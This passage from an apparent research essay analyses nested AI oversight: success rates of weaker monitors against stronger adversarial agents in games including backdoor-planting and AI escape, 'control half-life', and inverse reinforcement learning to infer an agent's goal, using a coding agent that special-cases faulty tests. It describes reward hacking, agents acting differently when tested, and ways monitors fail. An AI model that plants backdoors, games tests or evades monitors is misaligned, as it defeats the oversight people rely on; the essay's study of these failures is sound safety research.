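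Now take *G* = *D* = 800, so that the game is even when monitor and agent are equally capable. One step is best, with a success rate of about 1%. The agent is 800 points ahead, so the odds are 100 to 1 against the monitor, a 1 in 101 chance of winning. With two steps, the odds against the monitor at each link are only 10 to 1, but the chance of winning both is 1/11 × 1/11, or 1 in 121. The monitors are still 100 times as likely to lose both links as to win both, and in another 20 of the 121 equally likely outcomes they win one link and lose the other, which also counts as failure. More steps add more ways to fail, and a four-step chain succeeds 0.3% of the time.

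With equal slopes, nesting can therefore help only if the game favours the monitor at equal ability, and how much it can help depends on how strongly the game does so. If the game favours the agent, the firm does best to try once. In some of the cases that Engels and colleagues computed, nesting raised the log odds of success from −3 to 3, which is a rise in probability from about 5% to 95%.

When the game very strongly favours the monitor, the best number of steps approaches *G* × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap in general ability. A 1,500-point gap would call for 8.6 steps, which means nine in practice. Engels and colleagues considered only equal steps. Uneven steps might do better, particularly when some links are harder than others, so their success rates are a lower bound on what nesting could achieve within the model.

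Under the formula, if *D* stays at 400 while *G* increases from 400 to 800, the best chance of success goes up from 9% to 33%. Game skill then rises over a longer stretch of general ability, so the models along the way are weaker opponents. But in an actual game, a more capable final agent would normally have a higher game rating too, and success rates would fall.

### Success rates at a 400-point gap

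For each game, the paper used the fitted lines to find the best number of steps and the resulting success rate. These are the rates for a final agent 400 points more capable than the first monitor:

| Game | Monitors, as general ability rises | Agents, as general ability rises | Success rate of the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improve faster than agents | Improve | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improve | Hardly change | 51.7% |
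| Backdoor Code | Hardly change | Improve quickly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Hardly change | 9.4% |

A 400-point gap is large. By the Elo formula, Chatbot Arena's voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. That baseline applies only to a single step, since two random judges in a row would both be right only 25% of the time. Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames have no such obvious baseline, so their lower success rates do not show that their monitors were less skilled than the debate judges. Debate's 48% failure rate is also far higher than the standard for aircraft or reactors allows.

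Wargames has the lowest success rate for oversight even though its slopes are favourable, because escapes were common to begin with and the monitors started at a large disadvantage. The researchers had already tried to make the game harder for the escaping AI by limiting it to five actions and telling the Narrator to be strict, but this had little effect on the results.

Success rates fall further as the gap grows and are close to zero beyond about 1,000 points, according to the Engels and colleagues summary. The best number of steps increases with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one step is best for larger gaps, because by then the attackers have overtaken monitors of equal ability.

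All four rates depend on extending the lines beyond the range of the models tested. The experiments ran between February and April 2025. The summary counts 15 models and lists ratings for 14, from 1103 for the small Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o. The listed models span only 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. The calculation also assumes that neither line levels off, although the hypothesis includes levelling off.

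In Backdoor Code, the strongest attackers won only about half their games even against the weakest monitors, so a 10% success rate for the monitor comes only from extending the lines past the tested models. Stronger attackers did better only because more of their backdoors worked, and that improvement ends once nearly all backdoors work. The attackers' line would then flatten, making 10% too pessimistic, unless they also became better at hiding backdoors. Much stronger models might be expected to do so, in which case the line could continue or even steepen.

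Later researchers have begun to use the framework. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which studies deception in negotiations between stronger and weaker language models, uses it to examine how a difference in ability affects the chance that oversight fails. It summarises the results as success rates below 52% at a gap of 400 points. The figure is correct, but it describes Debate much better than the other three games, where the rate was below 14%.

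### How long control would last

A company that keeps building stronger models would have to run such a chain again and again. Suppose that it does so at regular intervals of length τ, that each attempt fails with probability *p*, and that one failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control after time *t* is then

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

and the time after which this chance has fallen to one half is

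*t*½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*)

One version of the paper misprints both formulas, adding a minus sign to the exponent in the first and omitting the logarithm from the denominator in the second. Engels and colleagues call the second quantity the control half-life.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of failure, the half-life is 69 intervals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the overall risk of losing control at 10 to 20%. If each attempt carried that much risk, the half-life would be between three and seven intervals. If each attempt failed as often as Debate does at a 400-point gap, it would be about one interval.

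Under the formula, the frequency of attempts matters as much as their safety. Doubling the time between attempts doubles the half-life, and halving a small failure rate *p* roughly doubles it too. But the formula treats *p* as constant, and a company that waited longer might attempt a bigger jump in ability, which would raise *p*.

Engels and colleagues also call *p* for superhuman AI the "Compton constant". According to an apocryphal story, the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after he and his colleagues estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000. Engels and colleagues hope more realistic games will one day give a comparable estimate for AI. The current rates come from four simple games in which every agent is an adversary, so they are not such an estimate.

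### Do the links fail independently?

Multiplying the chances of success at each link gives the chain's chance of success only if the links succeed or fail independently. If two independent monitors each succeed half the time, both succeed 25% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, both succeed 50% of the time, and if one always fails when the other succeeds, they never both succeed. Monitors that share blind spots would tend to fail together, which could make a chain somewhat safer than the formula implies.

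Other dependencies would make a chain less safe. The formula assumes that a promoted model monitors as well as its general ability predicts. But the firm's small monitor might promote a model that behaves well but is poor at finding backdoors, so the next link would start with a weaker monitor than planned. The four games cannot show how much this matters, because each tests a single link. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies could make errors accumulate or shrink along a chain.

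They suggest studying real chains by training each model on the judgements of a weaker one. Burns and others had tried this in 2023 with chess puzzles and found that going through models of intermediate size could work better than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's answers. Two papers from 2026 repeat the idea in other settings and reach opposite results.

*Trust Functions* (2026) built a chain of Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on strategy games. With ordinary training, the largest model scored 39.1 at the end of the chain, barely more than the 38.1 it scored when it learned directly from the smallest. When the researchers filtered out answers on which the teacher was less trustworthy, the chain reached 48.2, compared with 44.1 for direct training. It also did better than training on correct answers with the same budget.

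*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a method in which the larger model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the smaller model gives them. Every chain did slightly worse than direct training from the smallest model. At 14 billion parameters, for example, the chain scored 76.8% and direct training 77.7%. Longer chains also scored slightly lower than shorter ones. Possibly, each stage passes on only part of the information from the original teacher.

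These results suggest that what happens at each handover matters more than the number of handovers. The chain with the clear advantage checked which of the teacher's answers to trust. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) offers some support for small steps, since it found larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size. But its smaller gaps also came with larger teachers. A 7-billion-parameter model may teach better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one because it is more capable, and a chain has to produce that better teacher before it can use it. The students in these experiments were also not trying to fool their teachers, so the results provide little evidence about a chain with a hostile agent in it.

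### Does general ability predict skill at oversight?

The chain also depends on more capable models being better monitors. Chatbot Arena ratings are only a rough guide to monitoring ability, because a chatbot can win votes with friendly, well-organised answers without any skill at finding backdoors.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. When the task was easiest for the program, the models scored an average of 39 percentage points lower than it did. More capable models did not do detectably better, although a sample of nine can rule out only a large effect. Adding a sentence that told the monitors what to compare raised their accuracy to almost 100%.

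If this holds more widely, a monitor's place on the line depends on its instructions as well as its general ability. The firm might then gain more from a better prompt than from a more capable monitor. But whoever writes the prompt has to know what the monitor should look for, which is harder when the agent can choose a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

### What the adversaries were like

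Engels and colleagues prompted the agents in the four games to be hostile. They could not train them to deceive, because many were proprietary models that outsiders cannot freely retrain. They warn that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. Prompting also makes the ratings depend on how fully a model complies. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames at all, and a model that complied only partly would look like a weak adversary whatever its ability.

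In Wargames, the background story given to both sides describes OpenMind's AI as patiently planning its escape while appearing helpful. This gives the monitors an advantage over a real monitor, which would have to find out whether an agent is plotting anything. If a real monitor treated every agent as an enemy, it would reject a lot of good work.

Because every agent in the model is hostile, the success rates are also lower than they would be for a mixture of hostile and harmless agents. In the earlier example with *G* = 800 and *D* = 400, if each agent had only a 10% chance of being hostile and the monitor always accepted harmless ones, a single step would succeed 90.9% of the time and a four-step chain 90.7% of the time. Nesting would no longer help, because each additional promotion adds another chance of meeting a hostile agent. It would still help if hostility were concentrated in the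 more capable models, because the early promotions would then carry little risk. The best chain length therefore depends on how common hostile agents are and at what level of ability they appear, and the games measure neither.

### Why would a beaten agent be trustworthy?

The model's most important assumption is that once the monitor wins the game, the agent can be trusted to serve as the monitor at the next link. But in Backdoor Code, the monitor wins by finding a backdoor. The firm has then learned that the agent plants backdoors, which is a strong reason not to trust it with that role.

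The chain can continue only if somebody turns the beaten agent into a trustworthy one. Engels and colleagues describe using trusted models to "align" stronger ones, so a win has to represent both catching the agent and repairing it, although the games test only whether the monitor catches it. The firm could retrain the agent until the monitor found no more backdoors, but this might just teach the agent to write backdoors that the monitor misses.

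Even a repair that worked 90% of the time at each link would shorten the best chain in the example from four steps to three and lower its chance of success from 33% to 23%. To know whether a repair had worked, the firm would need to find out what the agent was pursuing afterwards. Mafia comes closest to testing this, because the villagers must work out which player has a hostile aim, but they already know from the rules that there is a hidden enemy.

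## Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a method for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent can do, and searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward. IRL works in the opposite direction, searching for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. This function describes the agent's goal.

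According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the cost function that an optimal controller was minimising, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to infer preferences from choices. They also explain why a monitor needs more than a reward function that fits the agent's present behaviour. Such a function may give wrong predictions when circumstances change, for example when the coding agent meets its first faulty test.

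### Why watching leaves many goals possible

The theory describes an agent's situation as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. For the coding agent, a state might be the contents of the repository together with the latest test results, and an action might be an edit or a command. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward is worth for every step the agent has to wait for it. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

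*f*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*f*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*f*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

The observer knows the states, the actions, the probabilities and γ, sees what the agent does, and has to find *f*.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action to another. Doubling every reward or adding ten to each leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

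A less obvious change is to reward the agent for reaching a state and penalize it for leaving. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let *s*′ be the state after *s*. In 1999, Ng and others showed that adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to a reward, where γ is the discount factor, leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 when the coding agent's tests pass and 0 otherwise. The agent gets an extra 9 when the tests start passing and loses 10 when it moves to a state where Φ is 0. If it moves there at the next step, discounting reduces that loss to 9, which cancels the gain. If it waits, it loses 1 at every step, and the discounted losses still add up to 9. Over the whole run, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

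A monitor that recovered the altered reward might conclude that the agent values passing tests, while one that recovered the original might conclude that it has no interest in them, even though both monitors would predict the same code.

A monitor can learn slightly more about an agent's goal if the agent sometimes takes its second-best action, because how often it does so depends on how strongly it prefers the best one. If the agent always takes its best action, the monitor learns only which action that is. Cao and colleagues assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action and λ measures how random its choices are.

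Even an unlimited record of such an agent does not settle its reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can pick any function *v* of the states and find exactly one reward that fits the observed policy and makes *v* the agent's expected future total:

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)]

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the observed probability of action *a* in state *s*, and E is the average over possible next states. Observation gives the first term but no information about the other two, which have the same form as the change that Ng and others described, with −*v* in place of Φ.

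Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and five actions in each, there are 500 unknown rewards. The five action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only four independent numbers per state, or 400 in total, which leaves 100 unknowns. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent takes an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. A coding agent might get its tests to pass because it wants passing tests, or because it wants its code to reach customers and the code must pass the tests first.

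### What experiments add

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same choices in every possible environment. Choosing between such rewards is like choosing whether to count money in dollars or cents. The ambiguity matters when two rewards lead to the same choices in the environment the observer has watched but to different choices elsewhere. An observer who can change the environment can reduce this second kind of ambiguity.

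In one example, an agent in a grid of rooms always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, but another square, *y*, lies on some of these paths and might be rewarding too. Moving the walls shows that *y* is rewarding. Another arrangement shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four steps away.

Amin and Singh then ask how many experiments an observer would need if it could rearrange the environment at will. The observer first finds the agent's favourite state by pairing off the states and letting the agent choose, in each pair, between staying put and moving to the other state. One experiment tests all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the least favourite state the same way. Then, at every other state, it lets the agent choose between staying there and taking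 a gamble, which leads to the least favourite state with probability α and to the favourite with probability 1 − α. The observer adjusts α after each choice until the agent values the gamble about as much as staying, which gives the value of each state on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number of experiments grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the precision. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the observer needs about 27 experiments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to narrow down the gambles. For a million states, it needs about 47.

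The result depends on generous assumptions. The agent must always choose optimally, its reward must depend only on the state it reaches, and the observer must see its full policy, including what it would do in states it never visits. The observer must also be able to make any action lead to any state, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. A dangerous agent adds another difficulty, because the observer has to offer it everything it might want to find out what it wants most. The firm would not want to test its coding agent by offering it control of its own training.

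Amin and Singh consider an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. At each step, a simple rule picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. This rule does nearly as well as possible for a given number of experiments, but no rule can separate two goals that lead to the same choices in every environment on the list.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a different rule. In their main example, a demonstrator walks through a maze to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Watching the same maze repeatedly would never reveal the other two goals. Their method estimates the reward from the walks so far, then picks the maze in which acting on that estimate would fall furthest short of acting on the true reward. After three mazes, it had located every goal and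 most of the lava. The rule ignores uncertainty that makes no practical difference. Similarly, the firm's monitor does not need to know which variable names the agent prefers, and should look for tasks where a mistake about the agent's goal would do serious harm. However, the maze demonstrations were meant to teach the goal, so the demonstrator had no reason to mislead.

Cao and colleagues show that an observer may not need full control of the environment. They prove that, for an agent that follows their choice rule, two policies with the same reward can be enough to recover that reward up to a constant, if either the discount factors or the environments differ in the right way. A patient agent gives more weight to later rewards than an impatient one, so comparing their policies separates immediate and later rewards, which a single policy mixes together. Changing the environment has a similar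 effect because the same action then leads somewhere else. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same problem with two or more experts who share a reward but act in different environments or with different discount factors.

The environments have to be "sufficiently different", a condition that *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps to explain. A shaping term changes the reward without changing the optimal policy. Suppose that adding one shaping term to the true reward in the first environment, and another in the second, gives the same altered reward. That altered reward would fit both policies, so the observer could not tell it from the true one. Two environments are sufficiently different if this is possible only in trivial ways.

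Retraining the coding agent with a new discount factor might change its goal as well, so the firm would probably do better to vary the tasks. The theorem also requires the observer to know exactly how each environment works, how random the agent's choices are and how much it discounts the future. These are strong requirements for a language model. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the usual assumptions about how agents choose are unlikely to hold for language models. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the conditions for identifying a goal fail if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

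### The coding agent as a worked example

A monitor with a short list of possible goals can avoid most of this complexity. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gives each goal on the list a starting probability, called a prior, and then updates it according to how well that goal predicted what the agent did.

Suppose the monitor considers two possible goals for the agent, correct code and passing tests, and gives the second a prior of 1%. The agent gets a reward of 1 for an outcome that satisfies its goal and 0 otherwise, and it chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(2 × reward). This is Cao and colleagues' choice rule, applied to a single decision with λ = ½.

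On an ordinary task, the agent can submit correct code, which passes the tests, or broken code, which fails them. Correct code is worth 1 under either goal and broken code is worth 0. Both goals therefore predict correct code with the same probability:

e² / (e² + 1) = 88%

When the agent submits correct code, the monitor multiplies the odds between the two goals by 88/88, so the odds don't change. After a thousand such tasks, the posterior would still equal the 1% prior.

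Correct solutions to ordinary tasks are still evidence against the agent being indifferent. Under the choice rule, an indifferent agent, whose reward is constant, chooses at random and so submits correct code only half the time. Ten correct solutions in a row therefore favour either of the two goals over indifference by about 290 to 1, which means a constant reward is no longer a good explanation for every behaviour.

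If a faulty test rejects correct code, the agent can submit the correct code anyway or write a special case that makes the test pass. An agent whose goal is to pass tests will write the special case 88% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent whose goal is to write correct code. Each special case therefore multiplies the odds that the agent's goal is to pass tests, rather than to write correct code, by e², or about 7.4.

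| Special-cased solutions | Odds of "wants passing tests" against "wants correct code" | Probability of "wants passing tests" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 7.4 to 99 | 7% |
| 2 | 55 to 99 | 36% |
| 3 | 403 to 99 | 80% |
| 4 | 2,981 to 99 | 97% |

The monitor can learn more about the agent's goal from three informative tasks than from a thousand ordinary ones. Evidence can also lower the odds, and the monitor divides them by 7.4 each time the agent leaves a faulty test failing. If an agent special-cased three tests and left three others failing, the probability would return to 1%.

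The monitor does not have to be able to write the code. If the firm plants the faulty test, it can tell the monitor in advance which test is wrong and what a special case would look like, so even a weak monitor can probably recognise one. In this respect, inferring a goal could be easier than ordinary code review, where nobody has told the monitor where to look.

The result depends on which goals the monitor considers. Suppose it adds a third, wanting the monitor's approval, and gives it a prior of 1% as well, leaving 98% for wanting correct code. If the agent expects the monitor to approve of code that passes, special cases are as likely under this goal as under wanting passing tests. After three special-cased solutions, these two goals each have a probability of about 45%, and wanting correct code has fallen to 11%. The monitor has good evidence that something is wrong but cannot tell which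 of the two goals the agent has. It could find out by announcing that it will reject special cases and then giving the agent another faulty test. An agent that wants passing tests would probably still write the special case, and one that wants approval would probably stop.

The 2 in exp(2 × reward) is also an assumption. A value of 1 would assume that the agent chooses more randomly, and the same three solutions would then raise the probability to only 17%. The monitor also has to assume that the three solutions are independent evidence. If the agent wrote all three special cases because it misread one instruction, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single case.

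### Recovering a language model's training reward

The first attempts to apply IRL to language models avoided the problem of listing goals by choosing the goal in advance. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

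To do this, they kept the original model fixed and added a single layer that turned its internal representation of a text into a score. They trained this layer on pairs of texts to score the non-toxic text in each pair higher, with a larger penalty for mistakes that favoured the toxic one. The observer was therefore the same size as the model it observed. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

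They also used the recovered rewards to retrain models from the starting point. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the original. For the larger model, the original reward had lowered the probability only slightly, from 23.7% to 22.2%, and the recovered reward had about the same effect.

The ambiguity that the theory predicts appeared in practice. Each of 60 rounds of training the scoring layer produced a different reward. Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight that classified sentences about equally well and found that some mainly punished toxicity while others mainly rewarded its absence. They regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That is reasonable for a developer who needs a training signal, but less helpful to a monitor that has to find out which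 goal the agent has. The researchers also knew to look for toxicity and sorted the examples by it, and the models had no incentive to hide their preference for non-toxic text.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, October 2025), by some of the same researchers, uses Bayesian inference to estimate a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. Each reward is again a weighted sum of features taken from the observed model's own representation of a text, and the distribution is over the weights. The method assumes that the trained model's answer to a prompt is probably better than the untrained model's, and it uses pairs of these answers to update the distribution in five rounds.

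The method worked on models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and generally worked better on larger ones. For toxicity, features from larger models separated good and bad answers more clearly. For helpfulness, a subtler quality, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on pairs of answers only from 72.5% to 72.9%. In these tests, the observer's features improved along with the observed model. A weaker monitor would have to rely on its own features, and the toxicity results give some reason to expect that it would recover less of the agent's goal.

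Keeping a distribution has practical advantages. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first round, which was still very uncertain, the model learned to avoid toxic words by going off topic, repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, without these faults. The method also became less certain about texts unlike its training texts, so an auditor could use that uncertainty to tell when not to rely on its score.

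The narrower distribution is weaker evidence. Bou and colleagues report that updating in rounds left a far smaller range of plausible rewards than a single update did, even at similar accuracy. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the evidence arrives all at once or in five batches, so any such difference on the same data would come from the method's approximations. A distribution can also narrow around a wrong answer if the true goal is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. As in the earlier study, the models had ordinary training and no incentive to conceal what they learned.

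Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train a separate scoring network to pick out one answer from a trained model among several from an earlier baseline. To succeed, the network has to give high scores to whatever the model's training made more common. Its scores correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher. When the researchers trained a new model on these scores, judges preferred its answers to the original trained model's about half the time.

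They then broke the recovered score into separate features and looked for ones that were unusually active in known cases of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. More than 90% of the features or outputs that the method flagged were genuine cases. The hacks included padding answers and refusing harmless requests. Detecting reward hacking is closer to what the firm needs, because special-casing a faulty test is also reward hacking. But the method can find the features behind a kind of hack only if it is given examples of that kind.

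Comparing a trained model with its baseline recovers only what changed between them, so it would miss a troubling goal that the baseline already had and training left alone. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains the change. The models they studied had learned bad habits but had no incentive to hide them from the observer.

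### Describing the reward in words

A list of weights is hard for a person to check, so *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, February 2026) expresses the reward in ordinary language. Its system, Obj-Disco, has more information than the earlier methods because it receives copies of the model saved throughout training and the reward for each answer.

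Obj-Disco uses a language model to examine how the answers to a set of prompts changed during training and suggest objectives, such as giving more specific advice. It keeps the suggestion that explains the most of the reward not yet explained, then checks that other language models can apply the objective's description consistently and that scores on the objective follow a predictable trend. It then looks for another objective, focusing on prompts where the objectives found so far explain the reward worst.

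The researchers tested the method on models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. To measure success, they trained new models on the discovered objectives and compared the true reward these models earned with that of the original models. The new models earned more than 90% as much in every setting.

A case study shows why this figure can mislead overseers. Chen and colleagues trained a model on a reward meant to encourage helpfulness, and ran Obj-Disco on it 34 times. In 58.8% of the runs, Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective, such as becoming more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. Asking a language model to list the objectives never identified a misaligned one, and checking a list of 15 prepared objectives did so in 44.1% of runs. Obj-Disco was clearly better than most of the alternatives, but it still missed the misaligned objective in about two runs out of five. In one run,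 the permissive objective had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific and clear advice and 0.27 for length. Leaving out such a small component would barely affect the overall fit, yet it is the one an overseer most needs to know about.

In one study, people found it hard to recognise an objective from its effects. They saw examples that Obj-Disco had selected and chose which of four objectives the examples illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With randomly selected examples, they did no better than chance.

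Obj-Disco uses what Chen and colleagues call a powerful language model to propose objectives for fairly small models, with more language models as judges, so it is also not a case of a weaker system overseeing a stronger one. It describes what training rewarded, which may not be what the trained agent pursues. The models had no reason to hide anything, and an agent with something to hide would have had to hide it in every saved copy.

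### Much smaller observers

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2025) comes closest to testing a weak observer. In the experiment, Llama 3.1-8B played 36 characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". The final phase produced over 1.5 million behavioural sequences, about 1.2 million of which remained after filtering.

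The observers were classifiers trained on sequences with known characters. The classifier for motivations had 1.3 million parameters, roughly 1/6,000 as many as the agent, and was 98–100% accurate. The classifier for belief systems had 21.4 million parameters, roughly 1/370 as many as the agent, and was only 34.0% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing.

The difference probably depends more on what the characters did than on the size of the observers. A character that wants wealth picks up treasure, and one that wants speed takes the shortest route. But a character that helps a stranger could be acting from compassion, following a rule or keeping things in balance. Among the belief systems, "chaotic evil" was the easiest to recognise, at 59.4%, and "lawful neutral" the hardest, at 23.2%. When Starace and Soule increased the share of rooms that tested a character's values from 30% to 81%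 and recorded the characters' questions, one type of classifier improved only from 19.2% to 23.0%. Larger observers might do better, and they leave open how much of the remaining information any observer could recover.

They conclude that behavioural monitoring effectively constrains what agents pursue, because motivations were easy to recognise. I think this is too optimistic. The four motivations were easy to recognise because each leads to different behaviour in ordinary play. The coding agent's possible goals all lead to correct code on ordinary tasks, so they are more like the belief systems.

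The agents also had no reason to hide their profiles. The researchers kept only games in which the agent acted sufficiently in character, which selected for behaviour that displayed the profile. Starace and Soule expect substantially lower accuracy for agents that try to avoid correct classification.

The most important result for nested oversight came when the researchers had three other models play the same characters and applied the original classifiers without retraining them.

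| Model playing the characters | Belief systems identified | Motivations identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, the original | 34.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |
| Random guessing | 11.1% | 25% |

The 70-billion-parameter model is a larger relative of the original, much like the next agent in a chain. It played its characters as convincingly as the others did, but it asked much longer questions, and the classifier labelled 99% of its games "lawful good". A monitor with this fault would judge a stronger agent favourably almost regardless of what the agent did.

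Retraining the classifiers on the new model might restore much of their accuracy, although Starace and Soule did not test this. The firm would need examples of the new agent's behaviour labelled with the agent's true goal, which the firm does not know. It could instruct the agent to play characters with known goals, as the researchers did, but a goal the agent acquired in training may affect its behaviour differently from one it is acting out.

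## Three limits on inferring goals from behaviour

The methods for inferring an agent's goal assume that the observer knows how competently the agent pursues its goal and what it expects its actions to do, and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Researchers have worked out what an observer could still infer when each of these assumptions fails. But their results assume that the observer knows much more than the software firm's monitor would, for example the agent's complete policy or even the outcome it is trying to bring about.

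### Unknown competence

In the worked example, the monitor assumed that the coding agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(2 × reward). Without a rule connecting what the agent wants to what it does, the monitor could not have inferred anything about the agent's goals from the special-cased tests. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; published at NeurIPS in 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann studied an observer who does not know the rule. They had humans in mind, whose mistakes are often systematic, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

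They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, so it includes the agent's skill, habits and biases. The agent's policy is

π = *p*(*R*)

The observer knows the environment and the whole of π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing. The observer only has to split π into *p* and *R*.

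Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy. In their one-line proof, they choose a planner that produces the given policy whatever reward it receives. An observer who allows any planner therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Very different explanations then fit the coding agent's record of correct code. The agent may want correct code and be good at producing it. It may want broken code but always choose the worst way of getting it. Or it may want nothing and have a fixed habit of writing correct code.

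The perverse agent's planner, −*p*, responds to any reward as *p* would respond to the opposite reward. The two reversals cancel out, so −*p* combined with −*R* gives the same policy as *p* combined with *R*. In the worked example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for correct code and 0 for broken code, and chooses in proportion to exp(2 × reward), writes correct code 88% of the time. An agent that gets −1 for correct code instead, and chooses in proportion to exp(−2 × reward), also writes correct code 88% of the time, because 2 × 1 and −2 × −1 both equal 2.

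Observing an agent in more environments reduces some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, but it may not show whether the agent is pursuing a goal or acting against it. Amin and Singh's experiments worked because their agent always chose optimally. An agent that had the opposite goal and always chose the worst action for achieving it would behave the same way, however the walls in its environment were rearranged.

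### Why simplicity does not settle it

The two explanations are almost equally simple, so preferring simple explanations would barely help the observer exclude the perverse one, even though it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies an explanation, and turning *p* and *R* into −*p* and −*R* takes little more than two minus signs.

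The explanation from habit also does well by this measure. A program that specifies *p* and *R* needs only a short addition to produce π, because it just has to apply *p* to *R*. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The explanation from habit consists of the policy and a short statement that the reward is always zero, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible.

Changing the measure of complexity does not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains even if the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring only the planner or only the reward to be simple also fails, because one of the bad explanations has a trivial planner and another has a trivial reward. An observer could require the planner and reward to be about equally complex, but this would probably still allow mixed explanations, which attribute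 behaviour to habit in some situations and to an artificial goal in others.

A technical weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as inserting a minus sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

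They also leave open whether simplicity favours the wrong explanation. They conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the bad ones, citing the intricacy of human biases, disagreements about what counts as irrational, and the long failure to find a formula. These reasons are weak, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest account of a complicated policy, and would then beat the explanation from habit by a small margin. However, the tie between *R* and −*R* does not depend on the conjecture.

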